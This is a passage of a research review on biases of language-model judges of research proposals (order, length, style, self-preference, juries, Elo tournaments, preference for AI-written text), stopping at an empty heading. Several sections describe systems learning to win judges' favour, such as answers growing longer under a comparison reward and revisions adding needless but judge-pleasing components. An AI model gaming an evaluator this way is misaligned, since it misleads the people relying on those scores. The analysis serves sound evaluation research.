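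Other judges favor the second text. *BayesJudge* (2026) found that swapping the order of two summaries changed Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict on 908 pairs. The model chose whichever summary came second in 794 of those pairs and whichever came first in one. The effect can also depend on what the texts contain. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), judges declared a tie whenever the two texts were identical, and an order effect appeared only when one text displayed citations and the other did not. A developer therefore can't rule out order effects by showing a judge two copies of the same proposal.

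The standard correction for order effects is to run each comparison in both orders and average the results. Suppose a judge gives proposal A a 70% chance of being better when A comes first and a 40% chance when A comes second. The average is 55%. If coming first adds 15 percentage points to either proposal's chance, the effect cancels in the average, and 55% is the estimate the judge would have given without it.

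Averaging over both orders helps less when a judge only names a winner. The figures for Opus 4.6 imply that it was right in both orders on 43% of pairs, right in only one on 46% and wrong in both on 11%. If the split verdicts count as ties worth half a point, its score is 43 + 23 = 66%, the same as its accuracy in a single order. Swapping the order does help identify the more reliable verdicts, because Opus 4.6 was right on 80% of the pairs where both orders gave the same answer (43 of every 54). A person could then review the split verdicts. Ordinary proposals should produce fewer of these, because the benchmark left out pairs that a panel of models had judged correctly in both orders.

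Scoring each proposal alone removes this effect, but every model that Ebadian and colleagues tested was less accurate when scoring this way, by 4 to 19 points. The order of the criteria in the instructions can still matter. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), a study of chatbot answers and summaries, using one fixed order instead of a balanced mix changed the top choice of even the least biased judge in 21% to 38% of cases.

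### Length and style

A preference for longer text biases judgements systematically. Chen and colleagues measured how often experts and model judges chose the longer of two proposals from systems of similar strength.

| Quality | Experts | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 55.8% | 58.9% |
| Novelty | 52.8% | 58.8% |
| Feasibility | 56.5% | 50.9% |
| Significance | 55.6% | 62.0% |
| Specificity | 58.7% | 58.1% |

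Experts also tend to favour longer proposals, so they partly share the model judges' preference. On novelty and significance, the judges' preference is about six points stronger than the experts'. On feasibility, the judges have almost no preference for length, perhaps because longer plans include more things that could go wrong.

Neither column proves a bias, because longer proposals may be better. But judges sometimes reward detail that makes a proposal worse. One judge in *Tampered ML* identified that the flawed version of an experiment leaked information to the model under test, but still chose that version. Its stated reason was that the flawed version disclosed the leak, while the original left the procedure unspecified.

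The usual statistical correction adds length to the Bradley-Terry model. Chen and colleagues fitted

$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\sigma\big(s_i-s_j+\beta(\log L_i-\log L_j)\big),$$

where $s_i$ is the logarithm of system $i$'s strength, $L_i$ is the length of its proposal, and $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns any number into a probability. The fitted $\beta$ measures how strongly length goes with winning, and the values of $s$ estimate how the systems would compare if their proposals were equally long. Applied to the experts' votes, the adjustment produced rankings that correlated with the original ones at 0.75 for specificity, 0.84 for overall quality and 0.88 for significance.

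This correction can remove real quality. Suppose system A beats system B 64% of the time, a lead of 100 Elo points, and writes proposals twice as long. If the fitted $\beta$ implies that doubling the length alone gives a 57% win rate, the adjustment cuts A's lead to about 51 points. That is fair if A's extra pages are padding, but not if they contain an experimental plan that B left out. The formula can't distinguish these cases because it uses only lengths and votes. The low correlation for specificity may be an example of this problem, since concrete detail takes words.

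A better test changes the wording and keeps the idea. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) took 600 research ideas from conference papers and had a language model write 15 versions of each. Some versions changed only the style, for example by making the text wordier, more confident or more insistent on its novelty. Others removed the substance or introduced a logical error. Human checkers judged that about 93% of the style-only versions in a sample had kept the substance.

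When the judges ranked all 600 ideas, a change of style replaced 4.6% of the top five and 15.9% of the top 30. A system that funds its top 30 would therefore swap about five ideas because of their phrasing. The paper's main measure of bias, the average size of the change in score, doesn't show whether wordier versions scored higher or lower. It also counts any randomness in the scores as an effect of style.

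Ji and colleagues tested four general-purpose judges and two models built for reviewing research. Telling the general-purpose judges to allow for style didn't reduce the average change in their scores when ideas were rewritten. A small trained model that describes a text's style to the judge before the judge scores the idea worked better. It reduced the average change for the general-purpose judges by only 11%, but they scored a plainly written strong idea above a heavily promoted weak one 90% of the time, up from 55%. For one of the reviewing models, the average change grew. The trained model also names the type of rewriting it detects, so some of the gain may come from recognising these particular rewrites. None of the six judges was among the strongest current models, which may be harder to mislead.

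A preference for length does more damage when a program trains on the judge's verdicts. While developing IdeaScientist, Liu and colleagues tried rewarding one component whenever a judge preferred its answer to a reference answer. The component's answers grew longer and more elaborate, its reward rose sharply to about 0.83, and then training repeatedly collapsed. A fixed scoring scale tied to the reference kept the reward stable at around 0.66, so the team adopted it.

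### Following the prompt

In TASTE, the scoring instructions told researchers and models not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question it was written for. The models often focused on this anyway when both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues had Fable 5 classify five models' explanations for their verdicts. It attributed 42% of the verdicts on pairs that shared a question mainly to how well the proposals answered it, compared with 5% on pairs with different questions. This is probably because developers train chat models to do what a request asks, and a question followed by two proposals looks like a request followed by two answers.

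Hiding the question is a stronger test than reading explanations. The table shows accuracy on the 18 pairs that shared a question.

| Model | Question shown | Question hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 31% | 47% |
| Kimi K3 | 33% | 53% |
| Opus 4.8 | 33% | 44% |
| Opus 5 | 22% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28% | 50% |

Hiding the question raised these models' average accuracy by 17 points, from 29% to 47%. They no longer usually chose the wrong proposal, but they did no better than guessing, while other researchers agreed with the labels 82% of the time. The gain amounts to only about three verdicts on 18 pairs, though 16 of the 19 models did better with the question hidden.

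Hiding the question can also remove useful context. On pairs with different questions, Fable 5 was more accurate when it could see the questions. A funder also needs to know whether each application fits the call, but it could check that first and then hide the call from the judge that compares the remaining applications.

### Self-preference

A judge that prefers its own model family's proposals may be right, because that family may write better ones. *Play Favorites* (2025) warns that comparing a judge's scores for its own text with its scores for other models' text can suggest a bias that doesn't exist. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) deals with this by subtracting a reference judgement of each text's real quality.

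Researchers have proposed two main explanations for self-preference. The recognition account is that a model can tell its own writing from other text and favours it. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) credits Panickssery and colleagues with showing in 2024 that leading models did both, and that models better at recognising their own writing favoured it more. The familiarity account is that a judge gives higher marks to text it finds predictable, whoever wrote it, and finds its own text especially predictable. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) attributes this finding to Wataoka and colleagues.

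Recent tests don't consistently support either familiarity or recognition as the explanation for self-preference. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference after controlling for quality and the judge's strictness. Yet labelling a text as the judge's own changed the score of the same text, which familiarity can't explain. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, judges ranked their own answers more favourably than outside judges did, even when the names were hidden. Revealing the names made the bias about 8% smaller, so hiding them is a poor safeguard. The judges favoured answers from related models about as much as their own, which fits familiarity at least as well as recognition.

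A simpler possibility is that a model that misses a flaw while writing will miss it again while judging. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had models judge whether answers met requirements that a program could check. When code failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own code as code from an unrelated model. GPT-5 made few errors of any kind, so this ratio compares two small rates. The ratio was below 2.2 for nine of the 12 judges. On an instruction-following test, only two judges showed a statistically significant self-preference. The bias was stronger in pairwise comparison than when judges scored one answer at a time.

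Liu and colleagues measured self-preference in five model judges of research proposals. They calculated how far each judge scored its own model family's proposals above the other judges' average, then subtracted how far it scored proposals in general above that average. Suppose a judge gives its family's proposals 8.0 and the other judges give them 7.2. If it scores proposals in general 0.5 points higher than the others do, its excess self-preference is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 points. They found a negligible excess for Qwen3.6-27B and a larger one for Claude Opus 4.8, and chose Qwen as their main judge.

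This measure can't detect a bias that all five judges share, because if they all overrate the same proposals, they agree with one another and the excess is zero. Two of the five, GPT-5.4 and GPT-OSS-120B, come from OpenAI, so each is part of the baseline used to measure the other's family preference. The measure also can't show whether a system has learned to produce what its judge scores highly. Qwen3.6-27B supplied scores for training IdeaScientist and then served as the main judge of the results. It rated the trained version slightly above the untrained one, while the human experts' preference between them was not statistically significant.

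### Juries of several models

Self-preference leads each judge to favour different text, so a jury of models from different families can dilute it. Suppose four proposals all deserve a 6. Models X, Y and Z each wrote a short one, and an outside model wrote a long one. X, Y and Z then judge all four, and each adds 0.9 points to its own proposal and 0.6 to the long one.

| Proposal | Judge X | Judge Y | Judge Z | Average |
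|---|---|---|---|---|
| X's, short | 6.9 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| Y's, short | 6.0 | 6.9 | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| Z's, short | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.9 | 6.3 |
| Outside model's, long | 6.6 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 6.6 |

The average spreads self-preference evenly among the three jurors' proposals, but the long proposal keeps its full 0.6 points for length. The jury therefore ranks it first, although each judge alone would have ranked it second. A short proposal from the outside model would score only 6.0, so the jury also disadvantages model families without a juror. Barring judges from scoring their own family's proposals removes that disadvantage but leaves the preference for length.

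Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of judges from five model families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. The quality of the judges mattered more than the variety of families. Earlier, Goel and colleagues found that a vote of three models agreed with experts less often than the best of the three alone.

Model judges also make many of the same mistakes. Ebadian and colleagues tested whether three strong models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, picked the sounder of two proposals whichever was shown first. On average, each model did so on 69% of the 1,858 pairs. If their errors were independent, all three would have failed on at most 53 pairs, but all three failed on 290. Human reviewers checked 79 of these and confirmed the planted flaw in only 52, so some of the pairs are faulty. If that share is typical, about 190 genuine shared failures remain.

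At least two of the three models were right on 72% of pairs. If their errors had been independent, this would have been 78%. The newer Opus 5 reached 78% on its own, so replacing the three models with one better judge would have improved accuracy more than voting did.

A jury can't correct a preference that all its members share, such as a liking for AI-written text. To detect a shared preference, a developer needs evidence from outside the jury, such as expert scores or pairs with a known answer. For length, the developer could have the jury compare short and padded versions of the same proposals. If the padded version wins 60% of the time, padding alone explains the lead. The developer can then estimate $\beta$ from these pairs instead of from ordinary votes, so that the adjustment no longer penalises proposals that are longer because they contain more content.

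## What a tournament does to a judge's errors

A tournament combines one judge's verdicts on many pairs of proposals, whereas a jury combines several judges' verdicts on one pair. A judge who is often wrong about single pairs can still produce a good ranking through a tournament if the errors are of certain kinds, but the method fails completely for other kinds.

### The first tournaments

In their 2024 study, Si and colleagues needed a way to rank the roughly 200 ideas left on each topic after they removed duplicates. To find one, they used 1,200 ICLR 2024 conference submissions, whose review scores and decisions are public. Language models were poor at predicting the scores or decisions directly. The team then rewrote the submissions as proposals, paired accepted with rejected ones, and asked models to pick the accepted proposal in each pair. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right on 71.4% of pairs,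 Claude 3 Opus on 63.5% and GPT-4o on 61.1%.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet therefore judged the Swiss tournament that ranked the ideas. To choose the number of rounds, the team ranked the 1,200 submissions and compared the average review scores of the top ten and the bottom ten. The last column below is derived from the tournament format and shows how many submissions would have won every comparison.

| Rounds | Top ten | Bottom ten | Gap | Unbeaten submissions |
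|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.28 | 5.72 | 0.56 | 600 |
| 2 | 6.14 | 5.24 | 0.90 | 300 |
| 3 | 5.83 | 4.86 | 0.97 | 150 |
| 4 | 5.94 | 4.99 | 0.95 | 75 |
| 5 | 6.42 | 4.69 | 1.73 | about 38 |
| 6 | 6.11 | 4.81 | 1.30 | about 19 |

The team chose five rounds because the gap in average review score between the top ten and bottom ten submissions was widest there, but this is weak evidence. After five rounds, about 38 submissions are tied for first place, so points alone can't identify a top ten. If average review scores have a standard deviation of 1.2, the gap between two groups of ten has a standard error of about 0.54, which is larger than the fall from 1.73 to 1.30. The 1.73 is probably also too high, since it is the largest of six gaps measured on the same submissions. Still, the top ten outscored the bottom ten after every round, so the judge had some ability to distinguish stronger conference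 papers from weaker ones.

It is less clear that this knowledge carried over to new ideas. The lead author picked 49 AI ideas by hand, and 17 of them were also among the tournament's 49. That is well above the two or so expected by chance, but the selections still differed on two-thirds of the ideas. The human panel gave the hand-picked set slightly higher average scores on every quality.

Si and colleagues also tested whether models could separate the ideas reviewers placed in the top quarter from those in the bottom quarter.

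| Evaluator | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Human reviewers, compared with other reviewers | 56.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, pairwise | 53.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, direct scores | 51.7% |
| GPT-4o, direct scores | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o, pairwise | 45.0% |
| Reviewer from the AI Scientist program | 43.3% |

The model percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 60, which suggests a sample of 60 and a margin of error of about 13 points. If so, none of the five can be distinguished from guessing or from one another. Noisy labels explain part of the drop from 71.4%, since the reviewers barely agreed among themselves. Si and colleagues also warned that a model could match human agreement and still be a bad judge, because "we may be trading variance for bias". A model may be more consistent than people only because it always follows the same irrelevant cue.

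The format became popular anyway. For example, *EvoSci* (2026) describes a proposal-writing system whose evaluation tells the judge that a top conference accepted one of two ideas and rejected the other, then gives the winner one point.

### Idea Arena and an error that three judges shared

*Chain of Ideas* introduced Idea Arena, a round-robin tournament between five idea-writing programs and the ideas from real papers. GPT-4o compared every pair of entrants on 50 topics, in both orders, for a total of 1,500 comparisons. Ten researchers also compared the ideas, and GPT-4o agreed with them on 70.8% of matches. Agreement was lowest on novelty (66.5%) and highest on clarity (76.3%).

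The team repeated the tournament with two more model judges. The table shows average Elo ratings.

| Entrant | Researchers | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real papers | 1100 | 1115 | 1110 | 1145 |
| Chain of Ideas | 1085 | 1107 | 1107 | 1094 |
| RAG | 1029 | 950 | 936 | 938 |
| GPT-Researcher | 992 | 999 | 1003 | 1000 |
| ResearchAgent | 980 | 995 | 983 | 998 |
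| AI-Scientist | 812 | 833 | 860 | 825 |

All three models ranked the programs in the same order, placing RAG fifth, while the researchers placed it third. RAG is the simplest program, which only gives a language model some retrieved papers and asks for an idea. GPT-4o and Claude rated its feasibility about as highly as the researchers did, but marked it down on novelty, significance and expected effectiveness.

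If the researchers judged each pairing once per topic, the gap between two of their ratings has a standard error of about 28 points, so their 37-point preference for RAG over GPT-Researcher could be due to chance. But their rating of RAG is 79 to 93 points above the models' ratings of it, which is much harder to attribute to chance. Averaging the three models' ratings would leave RAG in fifth place. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) found a similar problem in other comparisons of AI systems, where judges tended to disagree with human votes on the same pairs as each other, and a majority vote of five judges did no better than the best single judge.

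### Google's Co-Scientist

Idea Arena ranks finished ideas. In Google's Co-Scientist, first presented in 2025 as *Towards an AI co-scientist*, the ranking also influences what the system writes next. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes the system as a set of Gemini-based programs that write, review and revise scientific hypotheses and research proposals.

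Each new hypothesis enters the tournament with an Elo rating of 1200. The system is more likely to match similar hypotheses, and it gives priority to new or highly ranked ones. Gemini simulates a scientific debate over several turns to choose between top-ranked hypotheses, but makes only a quick comparison of lower-ranked ones. Another program then combines, simplifies or extends the top-ranked hypotheses, and the new versions compete with the originals. The system also summarises recurring criticisms from the reviews and debates and adds the summary to its prompts for the next round. Google's *4 ways researchers are collaborating with Co-Scientist to solve big problems* reports that an "idea tournament" of this kind is now part of an experimental tool for researchers.

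Across 203 research goals, the AI co-scientist's later hypotheses earned higher Elo ratings than its earlier ones. On 15 goals set by seven biomedical experts, its ratings eventually passed those of other models and of the experts' own best guesses. But a Gemini model judges the matches that determine these ratings. In *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with an AI co-scientist*, which announced the system, Gottweis and Natarajan (2025) acknowledge that the Elo rating isn't based on "an independent ground truth".

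The team checked the ratings against GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Higher-rated answers were correct more often, and the top-rated answer was correct for 78.4% of questions, which shows that the tournament can find a right answer when one exists. Results were weaker on a dataset built from recent biology preprints, a test closer to real research. There, the system's reviews predicted which solutions were correct with an AUC of 0.597, meaning that a correct solution scored better than an incorrect one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

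Experts then ranked the outputs of Co-Scientist and three other models on 11 of the goals. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36 out of 4, and scored 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact. If the experts had ranked the systems at random without ties, each system's rank would be 2.5 on average, but the best of the four averages over 11 goals would be about 2.1. So the experts barely separated the four systems, although the Elo ratings gave Co-Scientist a clear lead. Gottweis and colleagues describe the two results as concordant but say the evaluation is too small for reliable conclusions.

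The laboratory results were more impressive. Oncologists read 30 top-ranked suggestions for treating a form of leukaemia with existing drugs and chose five, three of which inhibited cancer cells. The system also gave its top rank to a mechanism of bacterial gene transfer that collaborators had discovered but not yet published. The system and the experts achieved these successes together, and the tournament's contribution is unknown because nobody tested low-ranked suggestions for comparison.

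### Which errors more comparisons remove

Suppose the rating of proposal $i$ after $m$ comparisons is

$$r_i = q_i + b_i + \bar{e}_i,$$

where $q_i$ is its quality, $b_i$ is the amount by which the judge consistently overrates it, and $\bar{e}_i$ is the average of the errors that vary from one comparison to the next. If the three parts are unrelated, the correlation between rating and quality is

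$$\rho=\frac{\sigma_q}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_b^2+\sigma_e^2/m}}.$$

Only the last term under the root shrinks as $m$ grows. With variances of 1 for quality, 3 for consistent error and 12 for varying error, the correlation rises from 0.25 with one comparison per proposal to 0.47 with twenty. It reaches 0.49 with a hundred, and more comparisons cannot raise it above 0.50.

The same thing happens with a single pair. Suppose proposal A is slightly better than B, so an unbiased judge would pick A 55% of the time, but the actual judge's bias toward B's style makes it pick B 55% of the time. The results below are expected averages.

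| Comparisons | B's estimated Elo lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 35 | −34 to 103 |
| 1,000 | 35 | 13 to 56 |
| 10,000 | 35 | 28 to 42 |

With 100 comparisons, the interval still includes the correct result, that A is better, but with 1,000 it no longer does. A bootstrap gives the same false confidence because it resamples verdicts that all contain the same preference.

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that the comparisons alone can't reveal such a preference either. Let $\theta_i$ be a text's quality, let $x_i$ be 1 if it is elaborate and 0 if it is plain, and let $c$ be the judge's preference for elaborate text. For any number $\delta$,

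$$(\theta_i+\delta x_i)+(c-\delta)x_i=\theta_i+c\,x_i.$$

So the results would be exactly the same whether elaborate texts are better or the judge is biased towards them. When Xu and colleagues collected 26 times as many comparisons, they gained no information about which explanation was true.

To measure how much this bias distorts rankings, they also built sets of 30 factual answers, each with a known number of true statements, added empty elaboration to some, and had 15 models compare every pair. On average, Llama 3.1 8B's top five included only half of the five best answers. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.8 and several other strong models found all five, although some of these models were tested on only one set. Strong judges may therefore be largely free of this bias, at least when the texts contain facts they can check.

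When the entrants are systems rather than single proposals, a tournament can remove more kinds of error:

| Source of the error | More comparisons of the same proposals | More proposals from each system |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when repeated | Shrinks | Shrinks |
| Judge misreads one proposal | Stays | Shrinks |
| Judge likes how one system writes | Stays | Stays |

This matters most when leads are small. Lei and colleagues report an average lead of 38 Elo points for their proposal-writing system, which corresponds to winning 55% of comparisons. A judge's mild preference for one system's style could produce that lead even if the two systems were equally good. Human scores also favoured their system, which is better evidence than a longer tournament would have been.

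### Picking the best of a thousand

A judge with a large consistent error can still be worth using. Suppose the judge's ratings have a correlation of $\rho$ with quality, and both follow bell curves. If both are measured in standard deviations above the average, a proposal with rating $s$ has an expected quality of $\rho s$. The highest of 1,000 ratings is expected to be 3.24, so a judge with a correlation of 0.5 picks a proposal whose expected quality is 0.5 × 3.24 = 1.62 standard deviations above the average.

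| Proposals in the pool | Expected quality, perfect judge | Expected quality, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 1.9 |

A quality of 1.6 is far better than a random pick, which would average zero. But a perfect judge could do as well with only 12 proposals to choose from. On average, about 110 of the other 999 proposals are better than the one the judge picks. Increasing the pool from 1,000 to 10,000 proposals raises the quality of the pick by only 0.3.

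The winner also looks much better than it is. With the variances used above, a correlation of 0.5 means that consistent error contributes three times as much variance as quality does, so on average three-quarters of the winner's lead over the pool is error.

A tournament's result depends on how well the judge's scores correlate with the correct scores within the pool. Landesberg warns that a judge can agree well with the correct scores overall and still rank the candidates within each set poorly. For example, a judge might recognise which topics tend to produce good proposals but be unable to tell which proposal on a given topic is best.

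### When a program learns from the winners

The problem grows if the winners serve as models for the next round of proposals. Suppose a program can revise a draft in two ways. Adding a missing control experiment improves the proposal and raises its rating by 10 Elo points, while adding a fashionable but needless component makes it slightly worse and raises its rating by 30. A program that keeps whichever draft rates higher will add a needless component every time. After ten rounds, the proposal is worse than when it started, but its rating is 300 points higher, which corresponds to an expected win rate of 85% against the original.

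Judges do reward changes of this kind. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) cites a test by Baumann and colleagues on 60 conference papers, in which an automated, mostly stylistic rewrite raised AI reviewers' scores without any new experiments. Similarly, IdeaScientist's answers grew longer when its training rewarded winning comparisons.

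The ratings in Co-Scientist would therefore rise whether the hypotheses were improving or only becoming more persuasive to Gemini. Gottweis and colleagues point out that the system doesn't optimise the Elo rating directly, but it does build new hypotheses from the top-rated ones.

Selection by a judge doesn't always cause visible harm. The Chain of Ideas program picks its final idea from three candidates using the same kind of comparison that Idea Arena uses to grade the program, yet researchers rated it only 22 points lower than GPT-4o did. *EvoScientist* (2026) describes a system that chooses its ideas with an Elo tournament. Expert judges preferred its ideas to those of four rival systems 82.5% of the time on novelty and 64.2% on feasibility. Those comparisons were between whole systems, so the tournament may or may not be the reason for the preference.

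### Three million comparisons of conference papers

The largest tournament of this kind ranked finished papers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (*From Replication to Redesign*, NeurIPS 2025) had GPT-4o mini compare random pairs from 7,158 submissions to ICLR 2024. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the verdicts, "accepted" the papers with the highest ratings, and counted how often other researchers had cited them.

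| Method of acceptance | Average citations |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 8.56 |
| GPT-4o mini, direct ratings | 11.41 |
| Human reviewers | 19.36 |
| Tournament | 20.00 |
| Tournament, same mix of research areas as the human reviewers | 18.97 |

With about 1,000 comparisons, the tournament did little better than chance. Citations rose steadily until about 100,000 comparisons, then levelled off near 20. This is the best evidence that a tournament can make up for a weak judge's errors. The full run of 3 million comparisons cost only about $1,350. Human-accepted papers had an advantage in citations, because presentation at the conference brings them readers.

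However, the tournament's choices differed from the reviewers' in consistent ways. Its top picks were closer in topic to other submissions than the reviewers' were at all five conferences the team studied, significantly so at three. Ten institutions supplied 43.8% of its top papers from ICLR 2023, compared with 27.0% of the reviewers' top papers. For ICLR 2024, the tournament accepted 12% of learning theory submissions, while reviewers accepted 50%. In robotics, it accepted 56% and reviewers accepted 32%.

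Random error can't explain these differences, because each paper was in more than 800 of the 3 million comparisons. Even so, the ratings had a correlation of only 0.24 with the human review scores. Noise in the review scores isn't the main reason the correlation is so low, because Huang and Zhou estimate that for ICLR 2025, a correlation of up to about 0.8 would still be possible despite that noise.

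Citations can't show whether the reviewers or the tournament is right when they disagree, because papers on popular topics or from well-known institutions also tend to be cited more. A judge that favours those papers would score well for the wrong reason. Matching the mix of research areas lowered the tournament's result by only about one citation per paper, so broad subject preferences explain little of its success. A preference for familiar topics and prestigious institutions may explain more.

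Huang and Zhou question whether the tournament itself caused the gain over direct ratings. They also used GPT-4o mini, on 232 submissions to ICLR 2025. Its direct scores correlated with the human scores at 0.42, and Elo ratings from about ten comparisons per paper correlated at 0.41. The direct scores were much less useful for making decisions, because nearly all of them fell between 6 and 8, and 87 papers shared the top score. On all 11,513 scored submissions, Huang and Zhou adjusted each method's cutoff so that it rejected the right share of papers. Direct scoring then agreed with human decisions slightly better than Elo did (kappa of 0.11 versus 0.08) and needed a quarter as many model calls.

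The two studies are fairly consistent. GPT-4o mini's direct ratings in the NeurIPS study also bunched up, mostly at 6 and 7, so choosing the best third meant breaking very large ties. A tournament spreads the entrants out, but it doesn't necessarily order them better than a well-calibrated score would.

### When to run one, and how to check it

A tournament is most useful when a judge's verdicts vary a lot when repeated, when its direct scores are bunched together, or when people will read the leading proposals before anyone acts on the ranking. In the example with 1,000 proposals, suppose the judge only picks a shortlist of 20 and a perfect panel chooses from it. The expected quality of the final choice rises from 1.6 to about 2.9, close to the 3.2 of a perfect judge who reads everything. With a more realistic panel, whose scores correlate with quality at 0.7, it is still about 2.3. These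 figures assume that the panel doesn't share the judge's errors. The oncologists who chose five drugs from 30 suggestions worked roughly this way.

To check a tournament, organisers need blind expert comparisons of proposals from different parts of the ranking. If experts pick the higher-rated proposal more often as the Elo gap widens, the ranking contains information about quality. They don't have to pick it as often as Elo predicts, because a judge with steady verdicts will produce large gaps from small differences between proposals. But if experts are still split evenly when the gap is 300 points, the ranking mostly reflects something they don't value.

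For a program that learns from its winners, the most informative comparison is between early and late leaders on the same topic. If experts would prefer the late leaders 65% of the time, about 85 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting that preference. The organisers should choose the pairs before looking at the results and keep the experts' verdicts out of the program's feedback. Otherwise the next round will be optimised for the experts' preferences, and their verdicts will no longer be an independent check.

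## Comparing scores of human-written and AI-written proposals

A judge's general preference for AI-written text doesn't affect the ranking if language models wrote every proposal in a tournament, because it raises all the scores equally, but it does if people wrote some of them. A higher average score for the AI-written proposals could then mean that they are better or that the judge prefers that kind of writing, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

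### A score as quality, offset and noise

Suppose judge $j$ gives proposal $i$, from population $g$, the score

$$s_{ij}=q_i+o_{j,g}+e_{ij},$$

where $q_i$ is the proposal's quality, $o_{j,g}$ is the amount the judge adds to every proposal in that population (the judge offset) and $e_{ij}$ is noise. Let a judge add 0.9 points to AI-written proposals and nothing to human-written ones:

| Proposal | Quality | Score |
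|---|---|---|
| AI-written, first | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| AI-written, second | 3.6 | 4.5 |
| Human-written | 3.6 | 3.6 |

The judge ranks the two AI-written proposals correctly and gets the gap between their scores right, because both scores include the same 0.9. But it scores the first AI-written proposal half a point higher than a better human-written one.

Averaging over many proposals removes most of the noise but leaves the offset. The gap that judge $j$ finds between the two populations is then

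$$G_j=(\bar q_A-\bar q_H)+(o_{j,A}-o_{j,H}),$$

where $A$ stands for AI-written and $H$ for human-written. A single judge's scores can't separate the two parts. If a human panel $P$ scores the same proposals as the model $M$, the difference between their gaps is

$$D=G_M-G_P=(o_{M,A}-o_{M,H})-(o_{P,A}-o_{P,H}).$$

$D$ is a difference of differences. Differences in proposal quality cancel because the human and LLM judges scored the same texts. General strictness also cancels, so a judge that scores every proposal one point too low, whether human-written or AI-written, has a $D$ of zero.

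$D$ measures how much more the model favours AI-written proposals than the panel does, but not which of them is biased. If the panel scores AI-written proposals 0.4 points too low, an unbiased model will have a $D$ of 0.4. $D$ can also reflect how widely a judge spreads its scores. If the panel scores AI-written proposals 0.3 points higher than human-written ones, and the model's scores differ only in being spread twice as widely, the model's gap is 0.6 and $D$ is 0.3, even though the model has no bias towards either group.

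### Eight physics projects, each planned four times

Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026), in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, collected the data this calculation needs. For each of eight projects, an expert supplied a title, a background paragraph and a goal. A graduate student or postdoc who worked on the topic turned these into a one-page plan. Students from neighbouring fields gave the same material to ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek and kept each model's first answer. This produced eight human-written and 24 AI-written proposals. ChatGPT then corrected the grammar of the human-written proposals, with instructions to change the content as little as possible.

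Four of the paper's authors, all faculty members or senior postdocs, scored the proposals blind from 1 to 5 on four qualities. Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5 did the same. The table shows the average scores.

| Writer | Human panel | Claude Opus 4.8 | ChatGPT Pro 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.52 | 3.59 | 3.47 |
| ChatGPT | 3.25 | 4.63 | 4.66 |
| Claude | 3.52 | 4.25 | 4.16 |
| DeepSeek | 3.74 | 4.53 | 4.41 |
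| Average of the three AI writers | 3.51 | 4.47 | 4.41 |
| AI lead over people | −0.01 | +0.88 | +0.94 |

The gap between the scores for AI-written and human-written proposals is 0.89 larger for Claude than for the panel, and 0.95 larger for ChatGPT. Wider use of the scale can't explain this, because the panel's gap is zero and stretching it would still give zero. Claude, ChatGPT and the panel gave the human-written proposals nearly the same score, so they disagree almost entirely about the AI-written ones. Both models preferred the AI-written proposals in all eight projects, while the panel preferred them in three.

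If scores are normally distributed, an offset this large means that a human-written proposal would outscore a randomly chosen AI-written one only about 10% of the time when either model is the judge, compared with about half the time when the panel is.

Liu and colleagues describe the preference as roughly one point in all four models they tried, but it was only 0.52 points for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6. It was 1.01 points for a version of ChatGPT that scored the proposals before guessing who wrote them.

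### Where the models and the panel differed

The gaps vary by quality. The last column below is the average difference of differences for the two main model reviewers.

| Quality | AI lead, panel | AI lead, Claude | AI lead, ChatGPT | Difference of differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity and structure | +0.08 | +1.13 | +1.21 | 1.1 |
| Choice of methods | −0.26 | +0.58 | +0.75 | 0.9 |
| Resources and tools | +0.17 | +1.21 | +1.13 | 1.0 |
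| Feasibility, timeline and risk | −0.07 | +0.58 | +0.67 | 0.7 |

The models are about as far from the panel on methods as they are on average, and closest to it on feasibility. Liu and colleagues call the models' preference for AI-written text weakest on methods, and it does seem comparatively mild there in the models' scores alone. But the panel thought the people had chosen better methods, which widens the gap.

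ChatGPT Pro 5.5 gave every proposal by ChatGPT and DeepSeek a 5 for clarity, the maximum score. It might have rated some of them higher if the scale had allowed it, so the true preference could be larger than 1.1.

Neither model noticeably favoured its own family's proposals. Both gave ChatGPT's proposals the highest average, although the panel ranked them last. Claude scored its own family's proposals 0.38 points below ChatGPT's, and ChatGPT scored Claude's 0.50 points below its own. These gaps differ by only 0.12 points, which is far too little to detect with eight projects.

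### Recognising the author

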